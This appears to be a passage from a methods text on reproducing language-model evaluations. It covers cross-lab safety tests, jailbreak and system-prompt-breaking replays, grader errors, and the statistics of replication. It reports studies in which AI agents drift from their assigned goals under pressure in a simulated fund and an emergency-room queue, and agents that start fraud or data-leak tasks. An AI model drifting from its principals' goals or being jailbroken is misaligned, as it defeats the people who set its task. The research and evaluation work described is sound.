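Rerunning the code takes little work and often reveals discrepancies. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the published files behind 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%), counting those in appendices, though a discrepancy need not change an article's conclusion. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited seven of its own claims and assumptions about how consistently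 language models describe the structure of a prompt. The audit needed no new data, and only one of the seven remained strongly supported.

Collecting fresh answers also tests whether the write-up is complete. In a rerun for *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), the software alphabetized the fields of the required answer format by mistake. The researchers kept those answers as a separate condition, restored the original order and ran the experiment again. But they hadn't saved the original requests, so they couldn't show that the new runs matched the old ones.

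New answers to the same 200 scenarios can't show whether those scenarios happened to suit the modified system. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), which studies whether models remember how certain a claim was, first used ten claims, all from office work. An early draft concluded that some Claude models showed the effect and others did not. With sixty claims, the effect in one of the models rose from 3.7 to 15.3 points, and the draft's conclusion proved wrong.

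Testing new inputs can also narrow a claim without overturning the original measurement. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4 had become less accurate on some tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost any capability. Its behaviour in response to certain prompts had changed, and it needed slightly different prompts to perform as well as before.

### What makes a second team independent

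A second team is independent if it has its own funding, writes its own scenarios, chooses its own judge and runs its own analysis. It also needs access to the same frozen versions of both systems, or it will be testing different ones.

An evaluator that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the field's independence. Judges from the same model family may also share a bias. Both judges in *Explicit, Not Longer* were Claude models, so their agreement could not rule this out.

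A rival laboratory could fund a repeat itself, although it has a stake in the result. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) warned that its results were not an exact comparison, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

Two of OpenAI's tests show how a comparison can go wrong even when the tester is careful. One used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of this gap. Their conclusion is more credible because it favoured a competitor. The grader often misread indirect refusals and made more mistakes on the Claude models. For example, one prompt asked how a landlord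 could turn away tenants with disabilities without saying so. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder to apply them equally, and the grader marked this as a failure.

The other test replayed conversations that human testers had developed to make particular OpenAI models break their system prompts. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, since nobody had searched for their weak points. A comparison is biased in this way when an adversary practises on only one arm.

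Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models, but it had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI had also found its reasoning models more robust in its own tests. Agreement between teams that used different scenarios and judges is stronger evidence than either team's result alone. If they had disagreed, it would have been hard to say why, because neither laboratory had repeated the other's tests.

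Government institutes have less of a commercial stake. An international network of them published the results of its third joint testing exercise in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes how teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the cybersecurity part. They first ran a common baseline with the same two models, tasks, temperature, token limit and number of attempts, and then each team varied one setting at a time. Two laboratories that plan to compare drift rates should also start with a common baseline, because a difference in its results would point to a difference in their set-ups.

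Changing the agents' prompt or removing one of their tools had no significant effect on how many tasks they solved. Raising the temperature reduced the success of one model, Model E, but not of another, Model F. The models also had different sampling settings, and Model F's excluded unlikely words, which may have protected it at high temperatures. The difference in results may therefore come from the settings rather than the models.

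A shorter account, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the labels and names Model F as the sensitive one. Two separate analyses in the full report show the opposite, so the shorter account is probably wrong. The raw runs would show which is correct.

The other part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran the main tests, and institutes from several countries scored the transcripts in their own languages. On average, two model judges disagreed with the human verdicts in about 23% and 28% of cases. They often disagreed when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, which people counted as a failure but some model judges counted as a pass. The human scorers also differed in how readily they marked difficult cases as impossible to assess, with some giving a verdict on nearly every case.

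Two teams could report different drift rates from identical transcripts. The second team needs its own judge, but it should apply the first team's definition of drift, with worked examples of borderline cases, because changing the definition too would mean estimating something else.

### Repeating the stock-trading simulation

Menon and colleagues repeated and extended the test of goal drift by Arike and colleagues. They kept the simulated fund and the hostile messages but tested mostly newer models, with 10 seeds each. Besides using the new score, they made the system prompt more explicit and dropped the distracting requests from co-workers, which had led to long exchanges without adding much drift.

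Any of these changes might have made the test easier. But the new test included GPT-4o mini, which Arike and colleagues had also tested. That model still drifted, while every newer model showed almost no drift over 30 steps. GPT-4o mini in effect served as a positive control, so the newer models do seem steadier.

The extension found a weakness that an exact repetition would have missed. The newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and continued it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally kept drifting. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the right goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten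 steps.

All the continuations in the first of these experiments started from a single drifting record. The 10 seeds show how much the models' behaviour varies after that record, but not how the models would respond to a different one.

Menon and colleagues also built a second setting, in which an agent ordered the queue in an emergency room. It was instructed to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. Most newer models again resisted the pressure. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under that pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The models may have recovered more easily because the emergency-room task was simpler, but it also involved different values and had only five seeds. Anyone warning that models inherit drift should therefore name the setting where it was observed.

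The repetition was only partly independent. Menon and colleagues had the original team's public code and thanked Arike for helpful discussions. Such contact prevents misunderstandings about the procedure, but any mistake in the shared code would affect both studies.

### How quickly findings about models expire

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on all the models and fitted a trend to show how the effect changed with release date. They called a finding "expired" if the fitted effect for September 2026 was a fifth or less of the published one.

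| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Many of the expired findings describe failures that newer models no longer make, such as inventing citations or abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. Newer models are also less susceptible to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), though not immune. But they are more likely to praise whatever the user prefers, so a team can't assume that newer models drift less in every respect. An expired finding may still hold for some models, because the verdict describes the overall trend.

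Queen and Zou treat reproduction checks as separate from measuring change over time. A reproduction check tests whether a new set-up can recover the published effect under the original conditions. The trend shows how the effect varies between models when the set-up stays the same. The trend cannot replace the check, because the oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024 and some of the findings are older, such as the 2023 finding that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. If a 2023 effect is absent from all 20 models, it may have disappeared before July 2024 or never existed.

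Chance may also have inflated the published effects of widely cited findings, so a finding could count as weakened even if the models had not changed.

Slow publication makes the problem worse. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some types of exam question, but which had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. So the invented team should put the names and dates of its systems in its main claim.

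### When the second trial finds nothing

Suppose a second laboratory applies the modification to a newer model and writes 200 scenarios of its own. The newer model drifts in 9% of them without the modification and in 8% with it. The first result may have been false, the modification may have helped only an older model that drifted more, or the new scenarios may be too mild. Testing on the next released model protects against p-hacking, but a failure to find the effect there would be just as ambiguous.

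The laboratory can distinguish these explanations by running the original two systems on its new scenarios, at the same time as the newer pair.

| Original systems on the new scenarios | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Standard 20%, modified 12% | The modification helped the older model but adds little to the newer one |
| Standard 20%, modified 20% | The first gap came from chance, or from the first team's scenarios or judge |
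| Standard 9%, modified 8% | The new scenarios are too mild, or the new judge misses drift |

Real results will be less clear, because each of these rates has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points. If the original systems show no gap, the laboratory can run them on the original scenarios. If the gap reappears, the result depends on the scenarios. If it doesn't, the laboratory can score the first team's transcripts with its own judge to see whether the two judges disagree.

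A trial can be repeated only while the original models remain available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* retried all 15 models named in its study on 17 August 2026 and found that 10 were no longer available. One of the 10 was Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can still run it. When a provider withdraws a model whose weights are secret, nobody outside the company can repeat the trial to check its result.

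### Why two significant results are a poor test

Many people would say that a repetition succeeded if both trials were significant. But if the effect is real and each trial has 80% power, the probability that both are significant is only:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

If an effect is real and each trial independently has an 80% chance of detecting it, one of two trials will succeed and the other fail 32% of the time, and both will fail 4% of the time. With five laboratories, all five would get a significant result only 33% of the time. If every laboratory must get a significant result for the finding to count as repeated, each extra laboratory makes a true finding more likely to "fail".

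Suppose the second laboratory repeats the invented trial with the original systems and 200 new scenarios. The standard system drifts in 36 scenarios (18%) and the modified one in 26 (13%). In 19 scenarios only the standard system drifts, and in 9 only the modified one does, so McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.09. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 10.1. These results agree quite well with those of the first trial, even though only the first trial's were statistically significant.

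The laboratory can check this by comparing the two estimates directly. The standard error of each gap is about 2.6 points, so the difference between the gaps is:

(8 − 5) ± 1.96 × √(2.6² + 2.6²) = 3 ± 7.2

This interval runs from −4.2 to 10.2 points and easily includes zero, so chance could explain the whole difference.

A prediction interval uses the same arithmetic before the second trial begins. It gives the range in which the new gap should fall 95% of the time if both trials measure the same effect:

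8 ± 1.96 × √(2.6² + 2.6²) = 0.8 to 15.2 points

The observed 5 points is well inside the range. The range is wider than the first trial's confidence interval of 2.9 to 13.1 because the second trial has its own random error.

A prediction interval can also show that two significant results disagree. If the second trial had 2,000 scenarios and the same rate of disagreement between the systems, a gap of 2 points would be significant too. But the prediction interval for a trial of that size runs from about 2.7 to 13.3 points, so the gap would be smaller than chance can easily explain.

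A small first trial makes this test too easy to pass. If the invented team had found its 8-point gap with only 50 scenarios, the prediction interval for a repetition with 200 would run from about −3 to 19 points, so a second trial that found no gap would count as consistent with the first. In that case, the laboratory should say that the first trial was too imprecise to contradict.

Pooling the two trials estimates the size of the effect from all the evidence. The usual method weights each estimate by 1/SE², so more precise trials count for more. Here the weights are almost equal, and the pooled gap is 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 10.1. Across both trials, only the standard system drifted in 41 scenarios, and only the modified one drifted in 15 (p ≈ 0.0007). The supposedly failed repetition has therefore strengthened the evidence that the modification reduces drift, but it has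 not shown a reduction of at least 5 points, since the interval still includes smaller values.

If the second laboratory chose to repeat this trial because its result was impressive, the pooled estimate of 6.5 points is probably a little high. The new estimate of 5 points does not have that bias, so the laboratory should report both.

Simple pooling also assumes that both trials estimate the same gap, although the modification may help more in one team's scenarios than in another's. A hierarchical model can estimate how much the effect varies between laboratories when many of them have reported results, but two trials are far too few.

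### What the first team has to release

A second team can repeat the trial properly only if the first one publishes, or at least shares, the following:

- the weights of both systems, or their exact dated version names and the date until which they will be available
- the training data and recipe for the modification and the sham-modified control
- every request exactly as the software sent it, including the system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings, and the order of any required output fields
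- all the scenarios, with their rewordings, calm versions and random seeds
- every response, including refusals, crashes and reruns, with its time and identifier
- the judge's version, prompt and verdicts, along with the human labels and scoring guide
- the analysis code, with a record of which runs produced each published figure
- the preregistration and all its amendments

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* also recommends testing how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, instead of only asserting that it is robust. The invented team could publish the gap under each reasonable way of handling refusals and failed runs.

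Some of this material may be dangerous to publish. Hostile inputs that work can help attackers, and developers may train future systems on scenarios that become public. The team can publish a hash of the sensitive files and share the files with laboratories that agree to keep them private.

For commercial models, the team should ask the provider to keep both versions available to outside testers for a fixed period, such as a year. If the provider refuses, the second laboratory should run its trial at the same time as the first, before either result is public.
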